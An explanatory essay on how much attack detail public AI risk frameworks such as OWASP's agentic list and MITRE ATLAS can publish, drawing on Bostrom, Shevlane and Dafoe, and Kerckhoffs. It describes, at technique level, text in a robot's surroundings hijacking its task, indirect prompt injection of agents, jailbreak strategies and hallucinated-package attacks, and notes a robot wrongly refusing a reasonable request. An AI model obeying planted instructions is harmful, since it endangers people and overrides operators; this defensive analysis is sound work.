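# How much detail a public AI risk framework can give before it becomes a playbook

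## What a public AI risk framework is and why its detail matters

An AI risk framework is a published document that names and classifies threats involving AI systems and usually gives ways to detect or reduce them. The classification is called a threat taxonomy. Government agencies, security communities, companies and academics now write frameworks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and for robots controlled by AI models. The frameworks are meant to help the people who build and run these systems prepare for attacks and misuse. Attackers can read them too, so an author has to decide how much detail to give about each threat.

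Attacks on robots that can read show the difficulty. Many newer robots, drones and driving systems send their camera images to a model that processes both pictures and language, and the model can treat words on a sign or poster as an instruction. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), a university news report, describes tests in which researchers misled simulated drones, a driving system using real road photographs, and a small robotic car in the corridors of an engineering building this way. Alvaro Cardenas, who co-led the work, said its purpose was to anticipate how such systems fail and design protections before anyone exploits those failures.

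A framework entry on this danger could be a single sentence stating that text in a robot's surroundings can redirect it. A fuller entry would explain where in the robot's decision-making the text takes effect, so that an engineer knows where to put a check. A still more detailed entry would explain why one sign works when another fails. That information could help an attacker, because holding up a sign does not always work. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the tests, includes two examples in which the driving system ignored a sign urging it forward and correctly stopped for pedestrians. The researchers then worked out how to make the attack much more likely to succeed, reached a success rate above 87% on the real robotic car, and released their code, data and attack materials so that others could reproduce the result and study defences.

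A framework's author might well stop short of that. But the one-sentence entry has a drawback too, because an engineer who learns only that robots may obey signs could decide to make the robot ignore all writing. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows why this is a mistake. In one trial, a user asked a robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, and a handwritten note nearby warned that the paint was still wet. The unprotected system ignored the note and went ahead. In another trial, irrelevant words in a nearby artwork made it refuse a reasonable request. The defender needs the robot to heed some writing and disregard the rest, and nobody can achieve that knowing only the name of the threat.

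### What agents and robots add to software risk

An agentic AI system carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools, with little human direction. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, contrasts such systems with plain chatbots. When someone tricks a chatbot, the failure often ends with the text on the screen, unless a person or another program acts on it. An agent works in a loop, observing its environment, choosing an action, carrying it out and using the result in its next decision. A hostile input at one point in the loop can lead to a changed file, a message to an outsider, or a false entry in the agent's memory that skews later choices.

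An AI agent has the authority to choose its own actions. It decides what to do based on what it reads, and it acts with whatever permissions its owner has given it. Ordinary programs also change files and send messages, but they follow steps that a programmer set in advance. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists privilege escalation (gaining rights that nobody meant to grant), emergent behaviour and gaps in accountability among the risks of this autonomy.

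Embodied AI is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world, such as a robot or drone. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place it where agentic AI overlaps with classical robotics. It combines the autonomy of a virtual assistant with a physical body like that of a typical factory arm, which has little autonomy. Because it can exert physical force, a robot can strike or cut somebody, and the injury can't be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup.

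*The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, makes the related point that to cause physical harm today, an AI system often has to persuade a person to do the work, and a capable robot would remove that obstacle. The paper concedes that persuasion would still be easier for current models than operating a robot. It also raises a more immediate concern about security. Developers have good reason to run the model on board the robot, to avoid delays and dropped connections, but a model is harder to secure outside the developer's own servers.

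Products are also starting to combine AI agents and robots. *Agentic Security*, John Sotiropoulos's 2026 slides for the US standards institute NIST, cites a humanoid robot, priced from $5,900, that relies on a language model and could be controlled by another digital agent through a programming interface. Anyone who took over that agent would also control the robot.

### What frameworks contain and who writes them

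Sotiropoulos co-leads the agentic security work of OWASP, an open-source community best known for its short lists of software risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced OWASP's list for agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The list names ten threats, including goal hijacking, tool misuse and cascading failures, and gives mitigations. The announcement ties six of the ten to a named incident or published exploit. The slides give each threat a definition, an explanation of how it works, an example and its impact, and list the mitigations together at the end. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, and a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the result.

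MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for government, maintains a larger catalogue called ATLAS, which records the tactics and techniques of attackers who target AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project whose members included JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Siemens produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. ATLAS now has a new release every month. Governments write frameworks too. On 1 May 2026, CISA and the National Security Agency, with partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published a 30-page guide to adopting agentic AI. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the five countries' first joint cybersecurity guidance on the subject.

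These documents list different kinds of things. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models withstand attempts to get round their safety training, separates hazards from attacks. A hazard is a category of harm, such as violent crime or loss of privacy, and an attack is the mechanism somebody uses to cause the harm. Perlo and colleagues' taxonomy for robots consists mostly of hazards (physical, informational, economic and social), whereas ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks. A detailed page on an attack may give away more than a page on a single hazard, because one mechanism can serve many harms and the page may help with all of them.

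AI companies publish their own frameworks for the most severe risks, and outsiders have begun to grade them on their level of detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 50% on a criterion about publishing its risk models. The company had published a list of threat scenarios for each area of risk but kept them general for security reasons. The graders wanted more detail, including the causal pathways from model to harm, with the sensitive parts redacted, so that experts could check the reasoning.

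### Who reads them

OWASP names its intended readers as organisations, security professionals, AI practitioners and policymakers. Security teams use a framework to decide what to test and what to watch for. Developers build it into products. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft now reference or embed OWASP's earlier list of agentic threats. Researchers use frameworks for a shared vocabulary. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a study of threats to robots directed by language models, takes its categories from community catalogues because they supply identifiers that others can cite. It also finds that no single catalogue covers such a robot adequately.

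Regulators also have a reason to read public risk frameworks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both rely on developers to assess large-scale risks but leave the method mostly undefined. Companies writing these assessments and officials judging them will probably use whatever frameworks exist.

Attackers are also part of the audience, as even advocates of openness accept. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) urges companies to publish their analyses of what could go wrong with their products, and argues that the benefits far outweigh the dangers. But it also advises companies to consider how a malicious reader might use what they publish, and acknowledges that disclosing an inadequate protection may make the weakness easier to find and exploit.

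AI models are the newest readers. MITRE plans an ATLAS AI agent that will draw on the knowledge base directly. Other models come across such texts incidentally, through web searches or in their training data. Maple and colleagues give exposure in training as one reason to keep test prompts private, since a model that has trained on the test will look safer than it is. An attacker who would never open a long technical document may get its substance, summarised and adapted, from a model that has read it. Agents can also pick up hostile instructions from the web pages and documents they retrieve, as Baek and colleagues describe, so a framework that printed such an instruction word for word would expose every agent that opened the page to it.

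### Four ways in which true information can do harm

The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from philosophy. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition does not settle whether to publish such information, because Bostrom set out only to catalogue the harms and left it to others to estimate how often they occur and weigh them against the benefits.

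Bostrom sorts the hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. Of the six forms in the paper, four matter for frameworks.

A data hazard comes from specific facts. A burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when the family will be home is more likely to succeed than one who doesn't. In a framework, the equivalent would be working code or exact settings.

An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. If a restaurant serves a good cake made without flour, its rivals learn that such a cake is possible, and a competent pastry cook can then work out a recipe. Bostrom observes that a bare idea "may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires", and that merely showing that something is possible can encourage imitation.

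In an attention hazard, the harm comes from drawing attention to information that may already be public. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former British intelligence officer. Bostrom calls the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

A template hazard comes from a pattern that people can copy, often without anyone putting it into words. In Bostrom's example of a bad role model, a child learns how to get out of chores by watching an older brother. Firms copy each other's organisation in a similar way. A case study that shows how a group of attackers divided up its work could pass on such a pattern even with every technical detail removed.

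A taxonomy without technical data can therefore still be hazardous. The one-sentence entry on robots and signs can give an attacker an idea they hadn't thought of. The choice of which risks to include can also help attackers. Bostrom points out that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has an enormous number of options to search. He adds that the better defenders focus their discussion on their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to the adversary. A top-ten list has this focus, as does the new ATLAS filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. The filter helps defenders set priorities, but attackers can use it to do the same.

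Bostrom's argument doesn't include a measurement of how much this matters in practice. A list like OWASP's draws on incidents that were already public, so the extra attention is probably of little use to anyone who follows the field. It could be more useful when an author works out a new threat and publishes it before any attacker has tried it. But silence also carries a risk, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

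### Uplift and playbooks

A text can carry a hazard without making an attack more likely. A publication's uplift is the increase it causes in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, compared with what the attacker could do without it. For example, if an attacker with a search engine and a weekend to work has a 30% chance of succeeding, and a framework raises this to 40%, the uplift is 10 percentage points, however alarming the page may look. Another reader may gain nothing from the same page, because they are too skilled to need it or not skilled enough to use it.

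Researchers already measure uplift from AI models. Jackson and colleagues describe studies that give novice hackers unrestricted access to a model, set them a challenge and record what they gain. The same design can measure uplift from a document. Maple and colleagues' test for anyone about to publish is whether the material merely documents a weakness or substantially cuts the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs to exploit it. Reducing effort matters even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed, because an attacker can repeat an easy attempt many times.

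A playbook is a text that lets its reader attempt an attack without working out the hard part. Security professionals also use the word for benign material, such as the guidance and scripts Cunningham and Dotter mention, which defenders use to rehearse an attack on their own systems. A good rehearsal script may have a lot in common with a good attack script.

Whether a text is a playbook depends less on its length than on whether it supplies the hard part of the attack, which varies from one attack to the next. In the example of the robot and the sign, the idea is easy but making it work reliably is hard, so even a long, frank discussion of the idea can fall well short of a playbook. If the idea is the hard part and any competent person could supply the rest, a single sentence might come close to being a playbook. Even a complete playbook gives little uplift if anyone can already find it,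 while a hint could give a great deal to an expert stuck on one step.

### Describing a threat and releasing a model

Disputes about openness in AI are often about releasing a model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that make the model work) or computer code, rather than publishing a framework. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats open-weight models as an especially severe case, because nobody can reverse the release and the developer has no safeguards left afterwards. Publishing text is also irreversible. Maple and colleagues treated every decision to disclose this way, because nobody can recall published results.

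Someone who receives model weights or code can run them directly, but a reader has to turn a description into action, and the reader's skill limits the result. An author can also edit a description sentence by sentence, keeping the part an engineer needs to decide where to put a check and cutting the part that would save an attacker a month's work. Someone deciding whether to release weights has far less room for that kind of compromise.

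The two decisions are easy to confuse because they are often made together, as when Burbano and colleagues published a paper and its code at once. They were separate for the MLCommons benchmark, because other people had already released the weights of all eight models tested. Maple and colleagues only had to decide how much to write about breaking the models. Their report gives the broad categories of attack, the scoring rules and the overall results, but withholds the exact prompts, the reusable templates and the code.

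## Levels of detail, from named harm to attack procedure

A description's level of detail is how far it goes from naming a harm towards giving a procedure that somebody can carry out. Computer security already has a scale of this kind in ATT&CK, the older relative of ATLAS and MITRE's catalogue of what attackers do inside ordinary computer networks. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces the catalogue to exercises on a live part of MITRE's corporate network. One team imitated known groups of attackers, another tried to detect them, and both needed the same list of things an attacker might do. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques, and Strom and colleagues counted 219 by April 2018.

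### Tactic, technique, sub-technique and procedure

ATT&CK describes an attack with four terms. A tactic is the attacker's short-term goal, such as obtaining login details. A technique is a way to reach that goal, such as extracting stored login details from an operating system. A sub-technique is a more specific version of the technique, such as extracting the details from a particular part of the system that stores them. A procedure is what a particular attacker did, including the tools they used. One procedure often combines several techniques, since an attacker may need to run a program and hide it inside another before reading the passwords.

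Sub-techniques and procedures are easy to confuse because both are specific. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes them by purpose, using sub-techniques to categorise behaviour and procedures to record what attackers have actually done.

Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK between high-level models and low-level databases of exploits and malware. High-level models such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into ordered phases, help people understand an attacker's overall aims. They don't show which individual actions the attacker takes, how one action leads to another, or which log, setting or countermeasure is relevant to each. Exploit databases describe particular flaws in particular software, often with code attached, but give little idea of when an attacker would want to use an exploit or how hard that would be. Malware databases usually leave out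 who uses a program and how, and they miss legitimate software that attackers misuse.

MITRE chose the middle level because it links an attacker's action to a way of detecting or stopping it. There are too many exploits for a defender to plan around each one. According to Strom and colleagues, defenders can do little more at that level than scan regularly, patch quickly and search for indicators of compromise, which are concrete traces of an attack such as a file's fingerprint or a network address. *Mitre ATTACK 101*, an introduction to the catalogue, points out that attackers can change those traces easily. They have a harder time avoiding the underlying behaviour.

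The MITRE paper gives the example of a routine command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders use it to orient themselves, but support staff also use it throughout the day. A defender who watches only for that command will raise many false alarms and miss an intruder who gets the same information another way. A defender who thinks about the technique (learning how the network is set up) will at least see that there are several commands to consider.

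MITRE also uses the link to defence to help decide where one technique ends and the next begins. When somebody reports a new behaviour, the editors ask, among other things, whether it needs a different detection method or countermeasure. If neither the way attackers carry it out nor the way defenders respond is different, it probably belongs in an existing entry. Other authors can use a similar test, because a distinction that changes what the defender does has a stronger claim to a place in a framework than one that changes only what the attacker does.

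Some early techniques in MITRE's catalogue were very broad and others covered a single narrow behaviour, which made the catalogue hard to read as it grew. MITRE added sub-techniques in 2020 to even out the level of detail, but some techniques had no natural subdivisions, so the levels are still approximate.

Strom and colleagues justify the middle level by its usefulness to defenders, which doesn't show that it is safe to publish. Testers who imitate attackers use ATT&CK to plan their operations, including ways around a network's defences, and real attackers could do the same.

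### A warehouse robot at five levels

ATT&CK starts from the attacker's goal. Public AI frameworks often start at a higher level, with a harm. Robots also differ from one another more than office computers do, so a framework can add another level between the general technique and the full procedure. That makes five levels. A robot that carries goods around a warehouse, guided by a model that reads the text in its camera images, can serve as an example for all of them.

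At the level of harm, a framework entry might read:

> A mobile robot in a warehouse injures a worker or damages goods because somebody has interfered with its decisions.

A safety manager learns from this entry to plan for sabotage as well as accidents, and might respond with general precautions such as a lower speed limit near people. The entry doesn't explain how to interfere with the robot, so an engineer can't use it to design a specific protection either.

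The next level adds the attacker's goal:

> The attacker wants the robot to abandon the task its operator assigned and do something else, such as leave its route or enter an area reserved for people.

The operator now knows to monitor the robot for departures from its assigned task. An attacker has learned very little, since anyone who wanted to sabotage a robot would have thought of this.

The third level gives the technique and its defence:

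> The attacker places text where the robot's camera will see it. The camera works properly and the model reads the text correctly, but the model treats it as an instruction from someone entitled to give one. The defence is to record where each piece of information came from, and to let text in the surroundings add to the robot's understanding of the scene without letting it change the task, start a movement or relax a safety rule. A separate component should check each plan before the robot moves.

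This entry follows *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences. The detail that the camera works properly matters because it determines which defence is needed. If an attacker instead distorts the image so that the robot sees something that isn't there, the engineer has to make the robot's perception more robust. Better perception doesn't help against a sign that the robot has already read correctly. A filter for malicious wording doesn't solve the problem either, because even an innocently worded sentence may be one that should not override the operator.

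By MITRE's test, the sign and the distorted image belong in separate entries, even though the robot may make the same wrong turn in both cases.

The fourth level would add the conditions under which an attack would work against a class of product. It would cover which common designs pass text from the scene to the robot's planner, which of them check the plan independently, and what access and physical surroundings an attacker would need. Liu and colleagues explain why such conditions matter for attacks made through the user's own commands. The model has to accept the malicious aim, the planner has to produce a matching plan, and the robot has to be physically able to carry it out. Many attacks that succeed on text fail at the last stage because the robot can't reach the place, lacks the skill or stops to avoid a collision.

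*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* shows how much work separates the third level from the fourth. Its threat analysis starts from the general catalogues, which describe techniques without reference to any particular system's design. To apply them to a robot, the researchers had to add robotics surveys and individual attack demonstrations chosen to suit the robot's architecture. They then examined the connections between its components one at a time. Such an analysis would be valuable to a company buying or integrating robots, but also to an attacker choosing among several makes of robot.

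The fifth level, the full procedure, would add the exact content and placement of the text for a particular model, any preparation, the order of the steps and a way to check that the attack works. A tester could use these details to reproduce the failure. But the third level already gives designers enough detail to decide that scene text should have no authority over the task.

### Where current AI frameworks stand

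The table places one entry or group of entries from each of several publications on this five-level scale. The last row comes from *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers. The ATLAS row comes from the July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020).

| Publication | Entry | Most detailed level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Perlo and colleagues | Purposeful or malicious harm | Harm, with a brief mention of techniques |
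| OWASP, list for agents | Agent Goal Hijack | Technique, with mitigations |
| MITRE, ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection; physical environment access | Technique |
| Liu and colleagues | Physical semantic environment | Technique and defence, with some product conditions |
| Li and colleagues | Adversarial attacks on visual perception | Technique, with an index of specific attacks |

Perlo and colleagues wrote for policymakers, and the level of detail in their entry on malicious harm suits that audience. They warn that robots and driving assistants already on sale inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them, so an attacker could get round the safeguards and, for example, cause deliberate collisions. They add, in one sentence, that the attacker might do this with a visual scene or a written instruction. Their accompanying overview lists jailbreaking and sensor spoofing as example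 mechanisms without explaining either. The remedies are equally general: mandatory testing, certification and clearer rules on liability, all of which a legislator can act on without knowing how a robot's planner works.

That generality has drawn some criticism. Li and colleagues distinguish their survey from a policy-oriented risk taxonomy, apparently the one by Perlo and colleagues, because the taxonomy doesn't analyse specific attack mechanisms or defences. The description is fair, but the omission is a defect only if the taxonomy's readers needed that detail.

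OWASP's entry combines a goal with a technique. The *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, a commentary by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, summarises it as an attacker manipulating an agent's natural-language input to change what the agent is trying to do. OWASP also maintains a fuller taxonomy of 17 threat types, according to Fidelis Security, another vendor. An engineer could apply the goal-hijacking entry to the warehouse robot, but would first have to recognise that a poster on a wall counts as natural-language input.

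Somebody using ATLAS for the same purpose would have to combine two entries. The entry on indirect prompt injection covers instructions that reach a model through a separate channel, and gives databases and websites as examples. The entry on physical environment access covers attackers who influence a model by altering the place where it collects its data. Neither mentions a robot or a sign. The case studies are more specific. Each describes what somebody did to a particular system, so it belongs lower on the scale than the general entries it illustrates. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) says that ATLAS makes realistic exercises easier to design because it is based on real cases and test demonstrations.

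NIST AI 100-2, the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, is harder to place because much of its value lies in its terms and definitions. A definition can identify a technique clearly without helping anyone carry it out. The terms and definitions are also explicitly not meant to be exhaustive (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*).

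Cisco's framework has four levels based on the same idea as ATT&CK's: 19 objectives, 40 techniques, 112 sub-techniques and an uncounted number of procedures. Chang and colleagues decline to catalogue the procedures because there are so many and they change so quickly. Their reason is practical, but attackers can read no more than if the procedures had been left out to deny them information. A list of working procedures would be the most dangerous part of such a framework and the first to go out of date.

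The surveys of attacks on robots give the most detail, though they do it by citing other people's work. For each published attack, Li and colleagues' tables give the name, year, type of system attacked and test data, whether the attacker needed full access to the model, and whether the attack was digital or physical. A reader can quickly find the papers that contain the procedures, which the survey itself leaves out.

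### What the words "abstract" and "detailed" conceal

Two entries at the same level can reveal very different amounts of information, because detail has several dimensions and an author can add to one without changing the others.

The most obvious difference in detail is whether the text names a target. ATT&CK describes techniques in general terms, whereas an exploit database identifies the software at fault. OWASP's list uses general categories but draws on real incidents, including the compromise of the coding assistant Amazon Q, according to a guide by the security vendor Cycode. Naming a product lets its users check whether they are affected, but it also shows attackers where to look. This matters most while the flaw is still open, and owners of industrial robots can take years to repair one.

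A text can also reveal where a weakness lies without explaining how to exploit it. Liu and colleagues describe every attack by the first boundary the attacker crosses, the mechanism, the path the effect takes through the system, and the final result. For the warehouse sign, the boundary is between what the robot may read and what it may obey. An author can state that boundary exactly and leave the mechanism vague. This is often a good trade-off, because engineers learn where to put the check, while attackers still have to find a mechanism that works there.

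The level of detail also depends on how much of the attack chain a framework lays out. A real attack usually takes several steps, and a catalogue of separate techniques leaves the reader to connect them. MITRE explains that ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order and that a given intrusion may not involve all of them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* recommends joining ATLAS techniques into a sequence and adding ordinary network intrusion steps from ATT&CK, so that an exercise tests the whole system. Even if every step stays abstract, an attacker who knows each technique but has never combined them could learn from this scenario which steps fit together.

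A measured success rate is a different sort of detail because it is only a number, and for robots it can mislead. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting at least two rates: the share of trials in which the robot's plan serves the attacker's goal, and the share in which the robot physically achieves it. Suppose that in 100 trials the attacker corrupts 60 plans but the robot carries out only 15 of them. The planning rate is 60%, the execution rate 15%, and a quarter of the corrupted plans turn into physical results. A defender who saw only the first rate would overestimate the danger, while one who saw both would learn that something after the planning stage was already stopping most of the attacks. An attacker would also learn from these rates whether the method was worth the effort.

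In ATLAS, MITRE instead labels the maturity of each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, in ascending order. Prompt injection as a whole is labeled Realized, while the indirect kind that applies to the sign is labeled Demonstrated. These coarser labels give an attacker much less information than a percentage for a particular model would.

Ranking attack strategies by how well they work can help attackers a good deal, even when every strategy is already public. ATLAS's entry on jailbreaks describes nine common strategies and doesn't rank them by effectiveness. Sorting the same nine by their success against a particular product would spare an attacker much of the trial and error, without making the list longer or more technical. A defender might also want the ranking, to decide which strategy to block first. It would take experiments to measure how much such additions raise an attacker's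 success.

Finally, an author can gather scattered facts. Li and colleagues published an online list of the literature with their survey. Liu and colleagues record the access each attack requires, how the researchers tested it and the main result, and they call for an open database that anyone could query and correct. Their counts already show where research on defence is thinnest. Only two of the 61 defence records cover the software and network links that connect a robot's parts, compared with six of the 58 attack records. They warn that the figures reflect academic attention, not how often real attacks happen. Still, such a collection may reveal a pattern nobody had seen, even if every fact in it had been public for years.

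### Hard cases for the scale

Grading an entry by its wording alone can mislead when the entry cites a more detailed source. Liu and colleagues' entry on text in a robot's surroundings describes only technique and defence, but it cites the *CHAI* paper by Burbano and colleagues, who released their code and attack materials. A reader can therefore get from the entry to a working attack in a few minutes.

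Security catalogues normally include references of this sort. ATT&CK's editors include technical references to help readers learn more, and Strom and colleagues list open-source code repositories among the useful kinds. The ATLAS entry on jailbreaks has 14 references, including a public collection of prompts and a tutorial on removing a model's refusals. MITRE knows that attackers read such material. Another ATLAS entry describes how an adversary who has chosen a target will probably look for earlier research on that class of model, including ready-made implementations of attacks.

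An author has to judge an entry and its links separately, because grading every entry by the most dangerous thing it cites would be too strict. For each link, the author has to ask how easily an attacker would have found the source anyway. A link to a famous paper probably gives an attacker almost no uplift, since finding the paper takes seconds, and it helps engineers check the claim. But a link to an obscure, working tool, placed beside the exact weakness it exploits, could save an attacker days.

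*RoboJailBench* (2026) raises a similar problem within a single publication. It derives a taxonomy of 18 security categories from Asimov's laws of robotics, industrial safety standards and accident reports. The categories describe the consequences of attacks, so on their own they belong near the top of the scale. However, the project also includes an evaluation framework that can generate attack materials and apply defences to models. Grading only the taxonomy would therefore make the publication seem more abstract than it is.

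An entry can be at the procedure level without being a playbook, because its level depends on the kind of fact it records, not on how complete its instructions are. ATT&CK's procedure examples are its most specific content, since they record what a named group or program did. But they are brief, often describe an old operation, and usually leave out most of what a person would need to repeat it.

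Stating some techniques, on the other hand, gives an attacker nearly everything they need. AI models sometimes refer to software packages or websites that don't exist. One ATLAS entry describes an attacker who creates the invented package or site, so that people or agents who follow the model's mistake get the attacker's version. The entry contains no code and names no target, so it reads like an ordinary technique. But the idea was the hard part, and a competent programmer would have little left to work out. Making the entry vaguer would hardly help, because developers need the same idea to know that an agent should confirm a package is genuine before installing it.

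## When published knowledge helps attackers more than defenders

Whether MITRE was right to publish ATLAS's entry on invented software packages depends on what developers and attackers each learn from it and what they can do with it, so grading its level of detail can't settle the question.

Computer security has a well-worn argument for publishing in such cases:

1. Attackers already have the knowledge, or will soon get it without help.
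2. Secrecy is a weak protection that sooner or later fails.
3. Defenders need the knowledge.
4. Defenders can act on it once they have it.

If all four premises hold, publication helps attackers little and defenders a great deal. AI researchers adopted this argument in 2019, after OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. A team at the University of Washington then built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code for building it. According to Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), the team argued that malicious actors could easily build such a model anyway, that defenders had to know the attack to prepare for it, and that "security through obscurity" doesn't work. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these reasons often held for software flaws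 but might not hold for AI research. They listed the factors that decide whether a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more.

The argument for publishing depends on attackers being well informed and defenders being ignorant. That happens with software, where criminals may exploit a flaw for months before the manufacturer learns of it. It is less likely when the defender is a large technology company. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that Facebook employed many AI researchers and would often be more likely than its attackers to discover the relevant insight.

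### What attackers already know

Shevlane and Dafoe call the first factor counterfactual possession, meaning that an attacker would get the knowledge even if nobody published it, whether by discovering it independently or hearing it from other attackers. The more likely this is, the less difference publication makes.

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, compared the premise to the efficient-markets hypothesis, the theory that share prices already reflect the available information. The comparison is useful because prices can reflect that information only if many well-paid people are looking for mispriced shares. A widely used program may also attract many people looking for flaws. Far fewer people are probably looking for ways to misdirect a warehouse robot, so an author has less reason to assume that somebody has already found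 them all.

Even for software, the premise that attackers already know about the flaws is only partly true. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, compared attacks on flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with attacks on flaws they had disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure sped up the attacks. If every attacker had already known about the flaws, how they were disclosed should have made little difference.

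A rough test for whether to publish a weakness is whether outsiders can already see it. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010), which analyzes when governments should release information that terrorists could use, gives two examples. If airport detection equipment routinely missed one class of explosive, an outsider would probably need substantial research to find out, so the government should keep quiet. But anybody can see that trains carry volatile chemicals past the US capital, because the wagons have warning labels. The paper suggests a directed internet search as a second test.

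Attackers also differ in what they know. A foreign intelligence service may have the expertise to work out everything in a framework, but publishing it could still help less capable attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe object to considering only the most capable attackers when judging what a publication gives away. They also distinguish between repeating a result and having the idea for it. Many people can rebuild a model from a research paper, but very few outside the research community could have come up with the paper's insight themselves.

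### The attackers who gain most

Attackers who gain new knowledge from a publication still have to understand it and put it to use. Shevlane and Dafoe call the ability to do this "absorption and application capacity" and divide it into three parts.

Receptiveness is whether attackers will come across the text and understand it, which depends partly on where and how the author presents it. Sufficiency is how much of what an attacker needs is in the text. A publication can contain everything, as a playbook nearly does, or leave the reader to find money, equipment and a good deal of further knowledge. Transferability is how easily a reader can convert defensive knowledge into an attack, or the reverse. The design of a detection system, for example, can show an attacker how to avoid detection. The Grover team found that the articles from their model that got past their own detector were harder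 to detect than unfiltered ones, unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

Together, these factors imply that the most capable attackers gain little, because they could discover the knowledge themselves, and the least capable gain little, because they can't use it. Attackers in between gain the most. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone" of capability.

Which attackers fall in the zone depends on the kind of knowledge published. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, the zone extends upwards to include very capable attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the Einstein case. If the publication includes working code that a beginner can run, the zone extends downwards to include beginners. They call this the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for unskilled hackers. One paper can extend the zone in both directions, because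 its insight helps experts, who could then write the code themselves, and its code helps novices.

Removing the procedure from a framework entry but leaving the technique mainly hinders less skilled attackers. It does little to stop an expert who lacked only the idea. How much the entry helps attackers also depends on their tools. AI models that explain technical texts allow less skilled people to use the entry, but a model that can find the same weakness unaided makes independent discovery easier, so the text adds less. Which effect is larger probably varies from one attack to another.

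### The excuse that somebody else will publish

Researchers also often argue that attackers will know anyway because another group is about to publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this may be true of an individual paper, but they argue that it shouldn't affect the decision. They think researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose five groups have each discovered the same dangerous method. Each expects the other four to publish, so it concludes that withholding the method would achieve nothing. All five publish, so each group's prediction was correct. If they had all followed a rule against publishing, only those five groups would have known the method.

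One group can't choose for the whole field. If the other four will publish next week anyway, holding back deprives defenders of a week's warning and protects nobody. Withholding works only if others join in, and when several publishers decide independently, the least cautious can undo the others' restraint. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is therefore more useful for setting a field's norms than for predicting the effect of one publication.

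They also exclude the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. This seems too strict for a framework, because an author who ignores what attackers can already download will overestimate how much the framework helps them. However, several authors can each add a small step, and truthfully call it minor, until the literature contains a playbook. An author can avoid both mistakes by taking into account what is already public but not what others might publish later.

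### What Kerckhoffs's principle covers

The premise that secrecy fails is summed up in the slogan "no security through obscurity". *Security Through Obscurity*, a blog post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, traces the slogan to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. His 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire* set six requirements for a cipher that an army would use indefinitely. The one that became famous was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

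Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material part of the system, such as the tables, codebooks or machines needed to use it, and not to the key. If many officers carried these materials, the enemy might capture a set in any engagement, so armies that relied on secret systems could give them only to their top commanders. In the modern form given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of keys, and its designers should consider everything else public knowledge.

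The principle is a rule for designing a system. Designers should assume that the enemy knows their method, but they don't have to publish it, and the principle has even less to do with publishing someone else's weakness. It also allows secrets. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire, explains that cryptographers keep secrets too but are careful about which kind they rely on. A key makes a good secret because its owner can use different keys in different places, which limits the damage when one leaks, and because anyone can calculate how long a random key would take to guess. A method has neither advantage. Sometimes defenders have to rely on a secret that lacks these advantages, as when a navy hides a troopship's route because a key can't protect the ship.

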